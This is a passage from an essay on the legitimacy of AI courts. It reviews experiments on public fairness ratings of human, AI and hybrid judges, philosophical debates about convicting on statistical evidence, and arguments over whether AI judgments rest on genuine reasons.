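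Holding a hearing and reasoning clearly can help an AI court offset people's preference for a human judge. This matters to a government that can afford hearings only before an AI system. It is less relevant to the intuition that AI judgment is illegitimate, which concerns two courts that differ only in who decides. When the human judge also held a hearing and reasoned clearly, participants again preferred the human by about half a point.

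### Beliefs about accuracy

Participants in these experiments also estimated how often the decision-maker was correct. They rated whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel that he had a good opportunity to make his case. The researchers used these answers in an exploratory mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate belief. They attributed 29.3% of the gap in the second experiment to beliefs about accuracy, 27.3% to beliefs about thoroughness, 12.0% to beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective, and 2.0% to beliefs about his opportunity to make his case (voice).

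This suggests that many participants did not believe what they had read. The story described the human and the algorithm as equally accurate, yet people seem to have rated the algorithm as less accurate. To that extent, the gap reflects doubts about accuracy that do not apply when the algorithm is at least as accurate as the human. Chen and colleagues think the gap could shrink or even reverse where a correct answer exists and people can see that algorithms find it more often than humans do.

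But the analysis also leaves a good deal unexplained, since 0.42 of 0.59 points remain after removing the part that passes through accuracy. Chen and colleagues classify thoroughness with accuracy as a "hard" factor, unlike understanding and voice, which they consider more distinctively human. This is debatable, because someone who thinks a defendant is entitled to have another person consider his case properly might well deny that an algorithm had "considered" all the facts, however accurate its decision. The small figure for voice is less surprising than it looks, because John got a hearing equally often from the human and the algorithm.

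Chen and colleagues assigned the decision-maker at random, but they could not assign people's beliefs about it. A participant who dislikes machines might rate the algorithm as both unfair and inaccurate for that reason alone, and the analysis would count this as accuracy explaining unfairness. The researchers adjusted for people's general trust in legal authorities, but they acknowledge that their analysis still depends on strong assumptions that nobody can verify. In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) studied decisions about policing, school admissions and refugee placement, and also found that beliefs about accuracy explained only part of the differences in fairness ratings. It remains uncertain how much of the fairness gap would persist if people believed that the AI court was as accurate as the human one.

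Some other evidence suggests that part of the intuition against algorithmic judges would remain even if people weren't worried about mistakes. In *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, Mok, Nanda and Anderson found that people thought identical risk assessments were less fair when these were attributed to an algorithm. In 2024, Taenyun Kim and Wei Peng asked about permissibility, which is closer to the intuition than fairness is. Their participants generally considered AI judges' decisions riskier and less permissible than human judges' decisions, though AI judges received slightly more social approval in cases about fairness. Answers also varied with race, as Biały and colleagues note in their review. In both studies, people may still have been worrying about mistakes.

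### A human with the final say

Courts that use AI today nearly always leave a human in charge, so comparing only a human with an algorithm omits the most realistic option. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, added that option in two experiments with 7,651 participants. People again judged decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration, but some read about a human judge, some about an algorithm, and some about a hybrid procedure. The researchers also varied whether the human's review was thorough or brief.

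People again thought the algorithm was less fair than the human judge. The hybrid procedure removed the gap, even when the human gave the case only minimal scrutiny. The first experiment, with more than 4,800 observations, had already produced this result, according to a 2025 abstract from the Amsterdam Center for Law and Economics (ACLE).

In a smaller study, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern. They told 264 people that a legal decision came from a human, an AI system or both together. Participants rated the AI judge lower on procedural fairness and on interactional fairness, which concerns how considerately a decision-maker treats people. They rated the hybrid about the same as the human. This is weak evidence on its own that people see the two as equally fair, though it is stronger when combined with the larger experiments. If the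 groups were the same size, each had 88 people, and a study that small would miss a difference of a third of a standard deviation about four times in ten.

The hybrid procedure closed the fairness gap completely among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. According to *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), the University of Hong Kong's announcement of a talk on the study, Black participants considered the hybrid courts less fair than White participants did. In the first experiment, the gap was significantly smaller among Black participants than among White ones, according to ACLE's abstract. One possible explanation is that people who have less confidence in human judges see less fairness lost when an algorithm replaces the judge, and less gained when a judge checks the algorithm. The experiments did not test this, and results for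 subgroups are usually less reliable than results for a whole sample.

### Human-washing

The hybrid procedure's success worries the researchers. They use the term "human-washing" for nominal oversight that makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. Suppose a sentencing system is too harsh on young offenders, and the public thinks it unfair. The ministry then has a judge glance at each recommendation and sign it. The system still determines every sentence, and the sentences are as harsh as before. But if people react as the participants did, they will now think the procedure about as fair as an ordinary court.

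It isn't clear why a brief review satisfied people. If they want a human to consider the defendant's case, they should care how carefully the human does it. Perhaps they assumed that even a quick look would catch the worst errors. Or they may have wanted someone to be accountable for the decision, which a signature arguably achieves. They may also have felt reassured by the word "judge" and paid little attention to the rest.

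In the earlier experiments by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, which concerned government agencies and not courts, participants rated hybrid procedures with a high degree of human involvement fairest. Not every hybrid procedure is human-washing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on real pretrial and sentencing decisions, which suggests that judges who use them still mostly decide for themselves. The risk of human-washing is greater where a system drafts the whole judgment, as in Abu Dhabi.

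### Reasons, stages and sympathy

Giving reasons, like adding a human reviewer, can narrow the gap. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested the effect of giving reasons on 4,250 people in Germany. In their stories about administrative decisions, an asylum seeker wants to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother wants a bilingual nursery place close to home, and a graduate wants to study for a master's degree in psychology. All three are refused, in a letter that either is signed by a human official or states that the decision was fully automated.

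The researchers varied what the letter gave as its reason. Some letters gave none. Others mentioned only the "applicable regulations", which explains nothing, or set out the general criteria. The fullest letters also applied the criteria to the individual. They did this either by giving the cause of the refusal, such as that the chosen nurseries were full, or by explaining what would have changed the result, such as applying to nurseries further away. Both individual explanations made human and automated decisions seem fairer, but they helped automated ones more. On a 7-point scale, and allowing for differences in participants' backgrounds, the gaps were:

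| Reason in the letter | Human-AI fairness gap |
|---|---|
| None | 0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" only | 0.68 |
| General criteria | 0.44 |
| Criteria and what would have changed the result | 0.21 |
| Criteria and the cause of the refusal | 0.19 |

After an individual explanation, the gap was no longer statistically significant for the asylum seeker and the student. For the mother it was smaller but still there. In the university story, when a human had turned the student down, the empty reference to regulations raised perceived fairness as much as a proper explanation did. When a machine had turned the student down, the empty reference also helped, but less than a proper explanation. People may assume that a human official had reasons even if the letter leaves them out, but not assume the same of a computer.

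These results may not carry over to criminal courts, where the stakes are higher and a sentence expresses blame. Henning and Langenbach also wrote the explanations themselves, and participants could not check whether they matched how anyone had reached the decision. A system that produced plausible individual reasons after the decision might win the same approval, which is a risk similar to human-washing.

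People's views also depend on which part of a judge's work the algorithm does. Barysė and Sarel divided that work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying the decision out. People generally thought it fairer to use algorithms for gathering information than for the other stages. Lawyers were more doubtful than others about automating the last stage. This fits Biały and colleagues' finding that, across many fields, people tend to view AI more favourably when they see it as adding to human abilities than when they see it as replacing human judgment.

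Apparent empathy may also make people more willing to accept an AI judge. In an earlier experiment by the Japanese psychologist Eiichiro Watamura and colleagues, participants watched clips of a trial. They trusted a robot judge that showed empathy with the defendant as much as they trusted a human judge, and accepted its sentence as readily. Lord Sumption's objection that AI cannot empathise may therefore matter less to the public if a system appears to do so. The experiment did not address whether such a system really empathises.

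### When people do not prefer the human

Some studies find no preference for human judges. In Japan, citizens sit with professional judges in serious criminal trials and help decide the verdict and sentence. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, asked 1,735 people in one experiment and 1,731 in a second to imagine themselves in that role in a murder case. In the first experiment, every participant received two recommendations, one from an experienced judge and one from an AI system that had learned from a large body of case law. One recommendation was always for prison and the other for a suspended sentence. Participants then marked their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

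The researchers expected people to side with the judge when a case called for sympathy. In the first experiment, some participants read about a woman who strangled her husband after he had regularly beaten her, and others about a woman who was fed up with her chronically ill husband. In the second experiment, the sympathetic case was a man who had killed his terminally ill mother. People were more lenient when there were mitigating circumstances, but it made no difference whether the judge or the AI had recommended leniency.

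Watamura and colleagues take this as a sign that jurors may give an AI's opinion as much weight as a judge's. It could also mean that the participants gave little weight to either. Someone who felt sorry for the beaten wife might have chosen a suspended sentence whatever the recommendation. The participants also made the final decision themselves, and a person can be willing to listen to an AI's advice while thinking that it has no right to sentence anyone.

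Other experiments have given mixed results. When Hayashi and colleagues asked people to act as jurors in a robbery and murder case, participants took account of sentencing requests from both human experts and AI. They deferred more to the humans when the decision was more serious and they wanted a heavier sentence. In a study of divorce by Yalcin and colleagues, people trusted a human judge more than an algorithm and were more willing to bring their case before the human. They trusted the algorithm even less when the partner they were leaving had mental health problems.

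Dutch respondents have been more favourable to machines. Natali Helberger, Theo Araujo and Claes de Vreese reported in 2020 that more people expected the fairer decision from AI than from a human. Respondents disagreed about whether it was an advantage that computers are less capricious than people. Watamura and colleagues note that participants in a Dutch experiment with 958 people also rated automated decisions in important judicial matters as more useful than those of human experts. Henning and Langenbach list further studies in which people preferred automation in traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement.

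In a laboratory experiment with real money at stake, the economists Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan let participants choose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute income among them. More than 60% chose the algorithm, and fear of a biased human did not explain the choice. Afterwards, participants rated the algorithm's decisions as fair as the human's but were less satisfied with them. They accepted any division that followed some principle of fairness, even one they did not share, and reacted strongly against divisions that followed none, according to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition (2022). People may therefore choose an algorithm in advance and still be less satisfied with its decisions, so a survey that measures only preference or only satisfaction will miss this difference.

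Whether a task is technical or moral does not fully explain whether people accept a machine for it. Most of Chugunova and Luhan's participants wanted an algorithm to handle redistribution, which is a moral matter. In the refund dispute, people thought the human arbitrator fairer even though the case depended on a technical question about a smudge. The studies also come from different countries and variously measure fairness, trust, usefulness and choice, so they contradict each other less directly than their headline findings suggest.

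### From fairness ratings to legitimacy

The ratings can help test factual claims, such as Lord Sumption's prediction that people will accept adverse decisions less readily from a machine. Research on human courts has found that people who think a procedure is fair are more likely to accept the result and obey the law, so lower fairness ratings for AI courts give his prediction some support. That support is indirect, because participants rated imaginary cases and did not face real orders. If the hybrid results hold outside experiments, a court might keep the public's cooperation by giving a human a fairly small part in the decision.

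The ratings come from bystanders, and a person on trial may see things differently. The innocent defendant in the stipulated case has good reason to choose the AI court, but might still have rated it less fair in a survey. In the 2022 experiments, John lost every time. Testing losses makes sense because losers are the people a court most needs to convince, but it leaves open whether the gap would be as wide if he had won. The experiments also predate the spread of chatbots, which may have changed how people imagine talking to a machine, although the 2026 replications suggest that any such change has not been enough to remove the gap.

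These findings don't settle whether an AI court would have the right to convict John. Chen and colleagues concede that people may be victims of "false consciousness" and think a robot judge is fair when it isn't. They imagine a court that holds extensive hearings that never affect the outcome, or gives soothing but false explanations. People could also think a fair AI court is unfair because it is unfamiliar.

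The ratings would bear directly on legitimacy if a court's right to decide depended partly on whether the public accepts it. On that view, a wide and lasting gap in ratings counts against an AI court even if the public has no good reason for its attitude. But the same view must also apply to the hybrid court. If a judge's hurried signature is enough to make the public accept that court, the signature would also help give it the right to decide, even though the machine still determined every sentence.

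## Why accurate statistical evidence is not enough to convict

Lawyers and philosophers have argued for decades about whether a court may convict someone on statistics alone. Most think it may not, even when the statistics make guilt very likely. If they are right, a way of reaching verdicts can be unacceptable for some reason other than its error rate, and that reason might count against an AI court too.

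### Prisoners and gatecrashers

In an example from the American legal scholar Charles Nesson, 25 prisoners are exercising in a yard when 24 of them attack and kill a guard while the other takes no part. A witness sees the attack from too far away to tell the prisoners apart. Prosecutors pick one of the 25 at random and charge him with murder, with no other evidence. The probability that he is guilty is 24 in 25, or 96%.

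A similar example concerns people who get into a stadium without paying. In the version in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012), 1,000 people attend and only ten have bought tickets. Prosecutors charge a man called John and can prove only that he was there. The probability that he is a gatecrasher is 99%.

Most people would not convict either man, although both probabilities seem high enough. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, cites a survey in which over two-thirds of judges equated "beyond a reasonable doubt" with a probability of 95% or less. Convicting all 25 prisoners would mean knowingly punishing an innocent man, but in the stipulated case everyone also knows that 16 of the 568 people the human court convicts are innocent. That share, about 2.8%, is larger than the 1% who hold tickets if there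 are ten ticket holders in a crowd of 1,000.

Perhaps statistical evidence differs from other evidence only in making the risk of error obvious. Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, points out that the risk of error in the prisoners case is plainly 4%, while nobody can put an exact figure on the risk of trusting an eyewitness. He doubts that this difference could support a strong moral distinction, but finds the intuition against convicting on statistics alone too persistent to dismiss. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues instead that statistics should be enough for a criminal conviction.

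### Wells's bus experiments

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells showed that the intuition that statistical evidence is not enough affects verdicts. He asked people to decide a civil case in which a bus had killed a woman's dog, but she could not tell which company owned the bus. Some participants learned that the Blue Bus Company ran 80% of the buses on that road. Others learned that an attendant had identified the bus as a Blue Bus, and that such identifications were right 80% of the time. A civil claimant only has to show that her case is more likely true than not, so either piece of evidence should have been enough.

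People who had only the traffic figures were much less willing to hold the bus company liable than those who had other evidence, even though both groups put the probability that a Blue Bus had killed the dog at about 80%. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999) write in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* that jurors react differently to an 80% chance than to evidence that is 80% reliable. So jurors do not simply work out a probability and check whether it is high enough.

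Wells's explanation was that a juror who clears the company has to conclude that the attendant was wrong, but can still believe the traffic figures. He also tried a version with tyre tracks that matched 80% of one company's buses and 20% of the other's. People were reluctant to rely on the match, but less so when an expert said it led him to believe a Blue Bus was responsible, even though his belief added no information about the bus. This suggests that people sometimes want a human to vouch for a conclusion, which may also be why a judge's brief review was enough to satisfy participants in the experiments on hybrid courts.

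### Thomson's causal link

In Thomson's main criminal example, Tice and Simonson both want Summers dead and, acting independently, shoot at him. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five. One pellet kills Summers, and nobody can tell whose it was. The probability that Tice killed him is 95%, but Thomson expects her readers to feel uncomfortable about convicting Tice of murder rather than attempted murder.

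Thomson starts from the point that a jury does more than express an opinion when it finds someone guilty, because officials will punish the defendant on the strength of its verdict. A jury that convicted by tossing a coin would act unjustly even if the defendant happened to be guilty, because its verdict would be true only by luck. She thinks a high probability does not remove this kind of luck. If Bert holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery, his friend Alfred can be 95% sure that Bert will lose. But Alfred should not tell him "I know you are going to lose" and encourage him to throw his tickets away.

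According to Thomson, a causal link between the evidence and the fact removes the luck. If a witness says that a taxi looked red to her, its being red would explain why. The evidence can also explain the fact, as when a taxi firm's drunken staff party explains why one of its drivers caused a crash that night. The number of pellets in Tice's gun has no such link to the pellet that hit Summers. Thomson does not object to all statistical evidence, since some of it does have a causal link to the fact. If the racial makeup of a firm's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the firm's refusal to hire a particular applicant.

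But a court can never be certain that it has such a link. Suppose a witness who is right 95% of the time says that Tice fired the fatal pellet. The jury can then be 95% sure that her testimony resulted from what happened, but the pellets already made the jury 95% sure that Tice was the killer. It isn't obvious why being 95% sure of a link is better than being 95% sure of the fact. Thomson herself calls it a very hard question why individual evidence makes people less reluctant to convict. Her forward links may also admit too much evidence. If addiction causes theft, a defendant's addiction has a possible causal link to the theft he is charged with, yet few people would convict him just because most addicts in his position steal.

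### Sensitivity and incentives

Enoch and colleagues ask what a court would have believed if the defendant had been innocent. They call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Before the result comes out, someone with one lottery ticket in a million can be almost certain that it has lost, but does not know this. Someone who checks the ticket against the numbers in a newspaper does know that it lost, even if the possibility of a misprint makes the chance of error the same one in a million. Had the ticket won, the newspaper would probably have printed its numbers.

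A conviction of John would not be sensitive. If he had bought a ticket, the attendance figures would have been practically the same, and the court would still have convicted him. A conviction based on a video of John climbing the fence would be sensitive, because the video probably would not have shown him if he had paid. DNA evidence is also sensitive, although experts express its strength as a probability. If the blood at the scene had come from somebody else, it would almost certainly not have matched the defendant's.

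Error rates show the difference between a verdict's probability and its sensitivity. Suppose prosecutors charged everyone at the stadium or in the prison yard and the court convicted them all.

| | Innocent people as a share of those convicted | Chance of conviction if innocent | Chance of conviction if guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison yard | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Stadium | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Human court in the stipulated case | 2.8% | 4% | 92% |
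| AI court in the stipulated case | 0.7% | 1% | 95% |

Innocent people make up a smaller share of those the stadium court convicts than of those the human court convicts, but only because the crowd contains so few of them. An innocent person in the crowd has no chance of being acquitted.

Philosophers disagree about whether sensitivity is exactly the right property. Ross lists several alternatives, including safety, which roughly means that the belief could not easily have been false. The legal scholar Michael Pardo prefers safety, while *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (Enoch and Spectre 2019) defends sensitivity against him. Martin Smith instead asks whether an explanation would be needed if the evidence proved misleading. When an eyewitness is wrong, there should be an explanation, such as bad light or a grudge, but there is nothing to explain if John turns out to be one of the ten ticket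 holders.

Enoch and colleagues raise a harder objection to their own account, which is that a court has no obvious reason to care about any of these properties. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their children. System A convicts only on sensitive evidence, or only when the court knows that the defendant is guilty. System B meets these standards less often but convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues think that choosing A would be a kind of fetishism. They suspect that knowledge has no legal value, and hold that if it has any, it matters only when accuracy is equal.

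They therefore justify the rule against convicting on bare statistics by its effect on incentives, adapting the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's argument about evidence of bad character. When John decides outside the stadium whether to pay, his choice will hardly change the proportion of gatecrashers. If the court convicts on that proportion, it will convict him even if he buys a ticket, so he may as well climb the fence. The law can deter him only if his chance of punishment depends on what he does. Sensitivity therefore matters to the law after all, because John has a reason to pay if paying would keep the court from convicting him.

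This is a good reason for a legislature to forbid such convictions, but it doesn't explain everything that seems wrong with them. If a court convicted the one innocent prisoner on statistics, he would be unlikely to complain that it had weakened deterrence. Convicting him in secret would also seem wrong, even though it would barely affect other people's incentives. Enoch and colleagues accept that some unease may remain where incentives don't justify it, but they think the law should disregard that unease.

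The incentive argument also favours the AI court in the stipulated case. If the courts' error rates measure how much committing the crime changes a defendant's chance of conviction, guilt raises that chance by 94 percentage points in the AI court, from 1% to 95%, and by 88 points in the human court.

### Moss on knowledge

The philosopher Sarah Moss holds that legal proof requires knowledge, so a court should convict only if it knows that the defendant is guilty. In her view, a court does not know this if its evidence leaves open a possibility of innocence that it ought to take seriously. It ought to take seriously the possibility that a particular person is an exception to a statistical generalisation about people like him. The attendance figures do not rule out that John is one of the ten who paid, so on this view the court does not know that he is guilty.

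The last premise is a moral rule, which Moss calls the rule of consideration. It explains why the objection to bare statistics resembles the objection to racial profiling, since in both cases someone assumes without checking that an individual is like the rest of a group. Smartt (2020), in *Reconsidering the rule of consideration*, argues that Moss's account of legal proof depends crucially on this rule and should be rejected. One problem is how to limit the rule. An eyewitness can also be mistaken, and a court that had to rule out every such possibility could never convict anyone. If the court may ignore a small risk that the eyewitness is mistaken but not an equally small risk that John is an exception, the rule seems to assume the distinction between eyewitness and statistical evidence that it was meant to explain.

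The choice between Systems A and B is also a problem for Moss's first premise. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* discusses this objection under the name "knowledge-fetishism". Enoch and colleagues mention one possible reply, which they leave others to develop. Perhaps it is appropriate to blame someone only if we know that he did wrong, and perhaps conviction is so closely tied to blame that it also requires knowledge.

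### Jorgensen on being treated as an individual

None of these philosophers was writing about AI. Jorgensen, in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, asks whether algorithms that predict crime violate a right to be treated as an individual. The tools she discusses estimate a person's risk from how often people with the same features were arrested or reoffended. COMPAS, the risk tool in Paul Zilly's case, uses up to 137 features from a person's file. But however detailed the profile is, the forecast still depends on how people with similar profiles behaved.

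American judges have objected to this kind of inference in a real case. A court had to decide how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled into the United States on eight trips, but it knew only how much he carried on the last one. It multiplied that amount by eight, and an appeals court sent the case back. Prosecutors then offered statistics about other smugglers who used the same method and were caught at the same airport. The appeals court rejected those too, because they concerned drug trafficking in general rather than Shonubi.

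Jorgensen thinks individual treatment means a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of law. She does not equate it with a more personalised decision, since an algorithm with enough data can personalise more than any judge. In her view, it is unfair to impose extra burdens on someone because they resemble people who have committed crimes. She therefore sets three conditions for using a feature to predict crime. People must be able to control whether they have it, they must be able to find out that officials use it, and any burdens they cannot avoid must be outweighed by benefits to those same people. Age, race and living in a poor neighbourhood fail the first condition. Jorgensen concludes that the right to individual treatment rules out most current uses of such algorithms in bail and street crime, though they might be acceptable against financial fraud.

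In *Beyond "Fairness"*, Sabera builds on Jorgensen's work to reject punishment that depends on predictions. In *(Re)Individualizing Criminal Law*, Ravid (2026) argues that risk tools turn the autonomous individual of criminal law into "merely a predicted object".

Jorgensen's conditions cannot apply to ordinary evidence at a trial. A man cannot control his height or his DNA, but a court may use both to decide whether he is the person on a recording or the source of a bloodstain. The law also does not have to announce in advance that mud on a boot might incriminate someone. Height is acceptable evidence when the footage shows a tall man, but not when the only connection is that tall men commit more robberies. Thomson's causal link explains this difference better than control does. Jorgensen accordingly sets aside algorithms that decide cases on the total evidence, because they raise very different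 problems.

### From bare statistics to an AI court

An AI court that receives only the charge and the defendant's age, address and criminal record might convict a man of robbing a shop because 97% of past defendants with his profile were guilty. All the objections to bare statistics apply to this conviction. The robbery did not produce his profile, which would have been the same had he stayed at home, and the profile does not rule out that he is an exception. He can reasonably complain about the conviction even if he did rob the shop.

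Another system might examine the evidence in the defendant's own case. The shop's camera recorded a man with a limp like the defendant's, the defendant's phone was nearby at the time, and his cousin says they were at home together. The system compares the recording with other footage of the defendant, detects that the cousin changed her account, and convicts. If the defendant had been innocent, the camera would have recorded somebody else and his phone would probably have been elsewhere, so the system would probably have acquitted him. Because the evidence is causally linked to the robbery, the prospect of conviction gives a person a reason not to rob the shop. The officials who enforce the conviction could even know that he is guilty without understanding how the system reached its verdict, much as a ticket holder can learn the lottery result from a newspaper without knowing how the newspaper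 was printed.

Jurors rely on their experience of other people when they decide whom to believe, much as this system learned from past cases how much to trust a cousin's alibi. Using statistics about other people therefore does not by itself set the system apart from jurors. Thomson accepts that all evidence may ultimately rest on statistics of this kind, but she cares whether they support a causal link between the evidence and the crime. Some critics make the separate objection that an AI system finds only correlations and cannot reason about a case, but the fact that the system learned from statistics does not prove this.

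Real systems might combine the two methods. Suppose two men face separate robbery trials, and in each the evidence is 30 times as likely to exist if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. The system has learned that 60% of defendants from the first man's neighbourhood are guilty and 90% of those from the second man's. Combining these figures with the evidence gives a 97.8% probability that the first man is guilty and a 99.6% probability that the second is. If the system convicts at 99%, it convicts only the second man, because of where he lives.

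If the neighbourhood figures are correct, using them makes the system's estimates more accurate. But innocent people from the second neighbourhood then run a greater risk of conviction than innocent people from the first, which violates Jorgensen's requirement that nobody face a disproportionate likelihood of false conviction. The AI court in the stipulated case might work this way despite its low overall error rate. Human jurors may also count a defendant's address against them without admitting it, but an investigator could test an AI system for this by changing the address in the file and running the case again to see whether the verdict changes. It would not be irrational for a legislature to forbid the system to use addresses, giving up some accuracy to treat defendants as individuals.

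So it can be reasonable to object to a verdict without claiming it is probably wrong. But the usual examples don't show that this kind of objection justifies convicting more innocent people. Refusing to convict the prisoner may let a killer go free but punishes no innocent person, whereas rejecting the AI court in the stipulated case would mean punishing more innocent people. A closer parallel would be a court that relied on fallible eyewitnesses instead of statistics that would lead to fewer wrongful convictions. The case for respecting the intuition against convicting on statistics is much weaker there.

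The objection also depends on what evidence a court uses, not on whether the court is human. It would apply to a human jury that convicted John on the attendance figures, but not to an AI court that convicted a robber because the camera recorded his face and his alibi proved false.

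## Deciding a case for reasons

Suppose the AI court convicts the robber on camera footage and a false alibi, then sends him to prison for four years. He might accept that the evidence was good and still complain that nobody decided his case for a reason. Operative reasons are the considerations that produced a decision, and justificatory reasons are those someone offers to show that it is right. The two can differ, as when a judge gives a man an extra year because she dislikes his accent but writes that it is for the knife he carried. The man has a complaint against her even if the knife did merit an extra year.

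If the reasons a court actually acts on matter in themselves, an AI court might wrong people even when it imposes the same sentences as a good judge and writes the same opinions word for word.

### The Martian and the syntax monster

Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that every AI judgment has this kind of defect. He borrows an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict human behaviour from the movements of particles. They could foresee the stock market's closing figure without thinking about brokers or prices. Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes one of these Martians a judge. It works out where the ink would have landed on the page if a human judge had heard the case, and issues the same document. He also invents a "syntax monster", which predicts the human judge's decision word for word from the patterns of characters in existing documents, including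 the parties' briefs.

Suppose one of these creatures orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. A human judge might answer that Tom borrowed the money and the law requires borrowers to repay. The Martian could truthfully say only that, given how particles were arranged, a human court's printer would have produced this order. The monster could say only that certain characters regularly appear with certain others. Neither answer gives a reason why Tom ought to pay, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably chuckle and walk away. He thinks AI judges are in the same position:

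1. A judge should decide at least partly on a normative basis, meaning a consideration of the right kind to justify the outcome, such as a legal rule.
2. An AI system decides entirely on the basis of correlations, or perhaps causal inferences.
3. Correlations and causes are not the right kind of consideration to justify a legal outcome.
4. So an AI judgment lacks a basis that it should have, even if every word matches a human judge's.

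A judge who applies a foolish rule still decides on a normative basis. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks most legal systems require such a basis and should continue to, so he concludes that AI judgments are not legally valid. He does not object to prediction in other work. The monster could replace an economist who forecasts markets, because the economist also relies on correlations.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi is willing to suppose that an AI judge is conscious, that it understands every word it writes, and that anyone can inspect how it reaches its decisions. He argues that an inspector would find only correlations. His objection differs from those of critics who say that machines are not conscious or that nobody can see how they work. If he is right, better engineering cannot remove the defect.

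### Volokh's persuasive judge

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that we should assess an AI judge by what it produces, not how it works. He proposes a test in which the AI and, say, ten average human judges write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts such as retired judges reads them without knowing who wrote which. The AI would pass if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average human's did. Volokh would test fact-finding separately, using recordings of witnesses in cases where the testers know the truth.

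Volokh imagines two designs for an AI judge. Judge Hal applies legal rules that programmers have given it. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them with an algorithm that compares them with precedents, a process that hardly looks like following rules. Volokh reasons that "rule-following is as rule-following does", so he would choose Robby if its opinions persuaded the panel more often.

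Volokh asks an AI judge only for reasons that support its decision, not for an explanation of why it reached that decision. His AI judge would write the most persuasive opinion it could for each possible outcome, then issue the one that scored highest. The opinion would cite law and evidence, but the judge would have chosen the outcome by predicting what persuades people.

Volokh accepts that we would condemn a human judge who chose the outcome most likely to persuade the voters. He could reply that voters care about things a court should ignore, while retired judges respond to legal argument. That is fair, but it makes his test only as good as the panel. If the retired judges shared a prejudice against young offenders, an AI judge could pass the test by catering to that prejudice, without mentioning age.

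Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that the court must actually have reached its decision on the right kind of basis. A justification written afterward is not enough, since onlookers could supply one even for the Martian's orders. He adds that in many cases nobody knows the right outcome beforehand, and there may not be one. The outcome is then right partly because it came from a process that people could defend in advance. He thinks we can defend the human process because it decides cases on reasons, and that we cannot defend in the same way a process that decides on correlations.

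This argument is strongest at sentencing, where the law may set only outer limits. A persuasive opinion for a four-year sentence does not show why the court rejected three years, and Volokh's AI judge could have written a persuasive opinion for three years too. But supporters of the AI court can also defend its process in advance by citing its accuracy and consistency. Ebrahimi Afrouzi has to show that deciding on reasons is valuable enough to outweigh those advantages, and his reply to Volokh mostly assumes this.

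### How much a normative basis is worth

Ebrahimi Afrouzi sets his standard very low to avoid the charge of idealising human judges. A judge who applies rules mechanically meets it. In a footnote, he says that a tyrant who decides on a whim also meets it, because a whim is the right sort of answer to "why?", even if it is usually a bad one.

Human courts can easily meet such a standard, but it is hard to see why a defendant should care about it. Suppose the robber could choose between a tyrant who sentences him on a whim and a syntax monster that gives him the sentence a careful judge would have chosen. It would be strange for him to choose the tyrant. A standard that required good reasons would matter more to him, but human judges would sometimes fail to meet it.

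A legislature might also supply the normative basis itself. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts breathalysers and traffic lights because the law makes the demand and only refers to the device. Suppose a statute required robbers to serve the term that an experienced judge would impose, and named an AI system to determine that term. The statute would then make the demand, and the system would predict the judge's sentence. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could object that drink-driving law states a limit, while this statute leaves everything important to the machine. But that objection is to the legislature settling too little, and it would apply equally to a statute that told human judges to impose whatever sentence seemed right.

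Juries raise a more serious difficulty in criminal cases. English and American jurors deliberate in secret and normally announce a verdict without giving reasons. The European Court of Human Rights considered this practice in *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), after a Belgian jury had convicted Taxquet of murdering a politician. The court held that jurors need not give reasons, but that the accused must be able to understand the verdict. The jury had answered 32 questions, but only four concerned Taxquet, and these were too vague for him to understand why it had found him guilty.

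Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls the objection from juries powerful and is not sure he can answer it. One answer he considers is that jurors decide questions of fact, which people may properly settle using correlations, as the economist does. He recognizes that AI jurors would then be acceptable too, and says this may not be a terrible outcome. This is a large concession in the stipulated case, because the AI court spares the twelve innocent people through better fact-finding. A country could therefore let AI decide who committed the robbery, leave the law and the sentence to a human judge, and satisfy his requirement.

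He also considers arguing that each juror has an undisclosed normative basis for their vote. This would preserve the objection to AI verdicts, but the defendant would then have only a right that someone in the jury room had reasons, not a right to learn them.

### What human judges know about their reasons

Judges' written reasons can omit what most affected them. In the war crimes experiment that Posner and Saran repeated with GPT-4o, sympathy for the defendant swayed the federal judges and precedent did not. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, who published the original study in 2016, found that the share of judges who upheld the conviction was 45 percentage points higher when the defendant was unsympathetic, though the size of the effect is uncertain because only 31 judges took part. Yet the judges wrote about precedent and policy, and did not mention the defendant's character.

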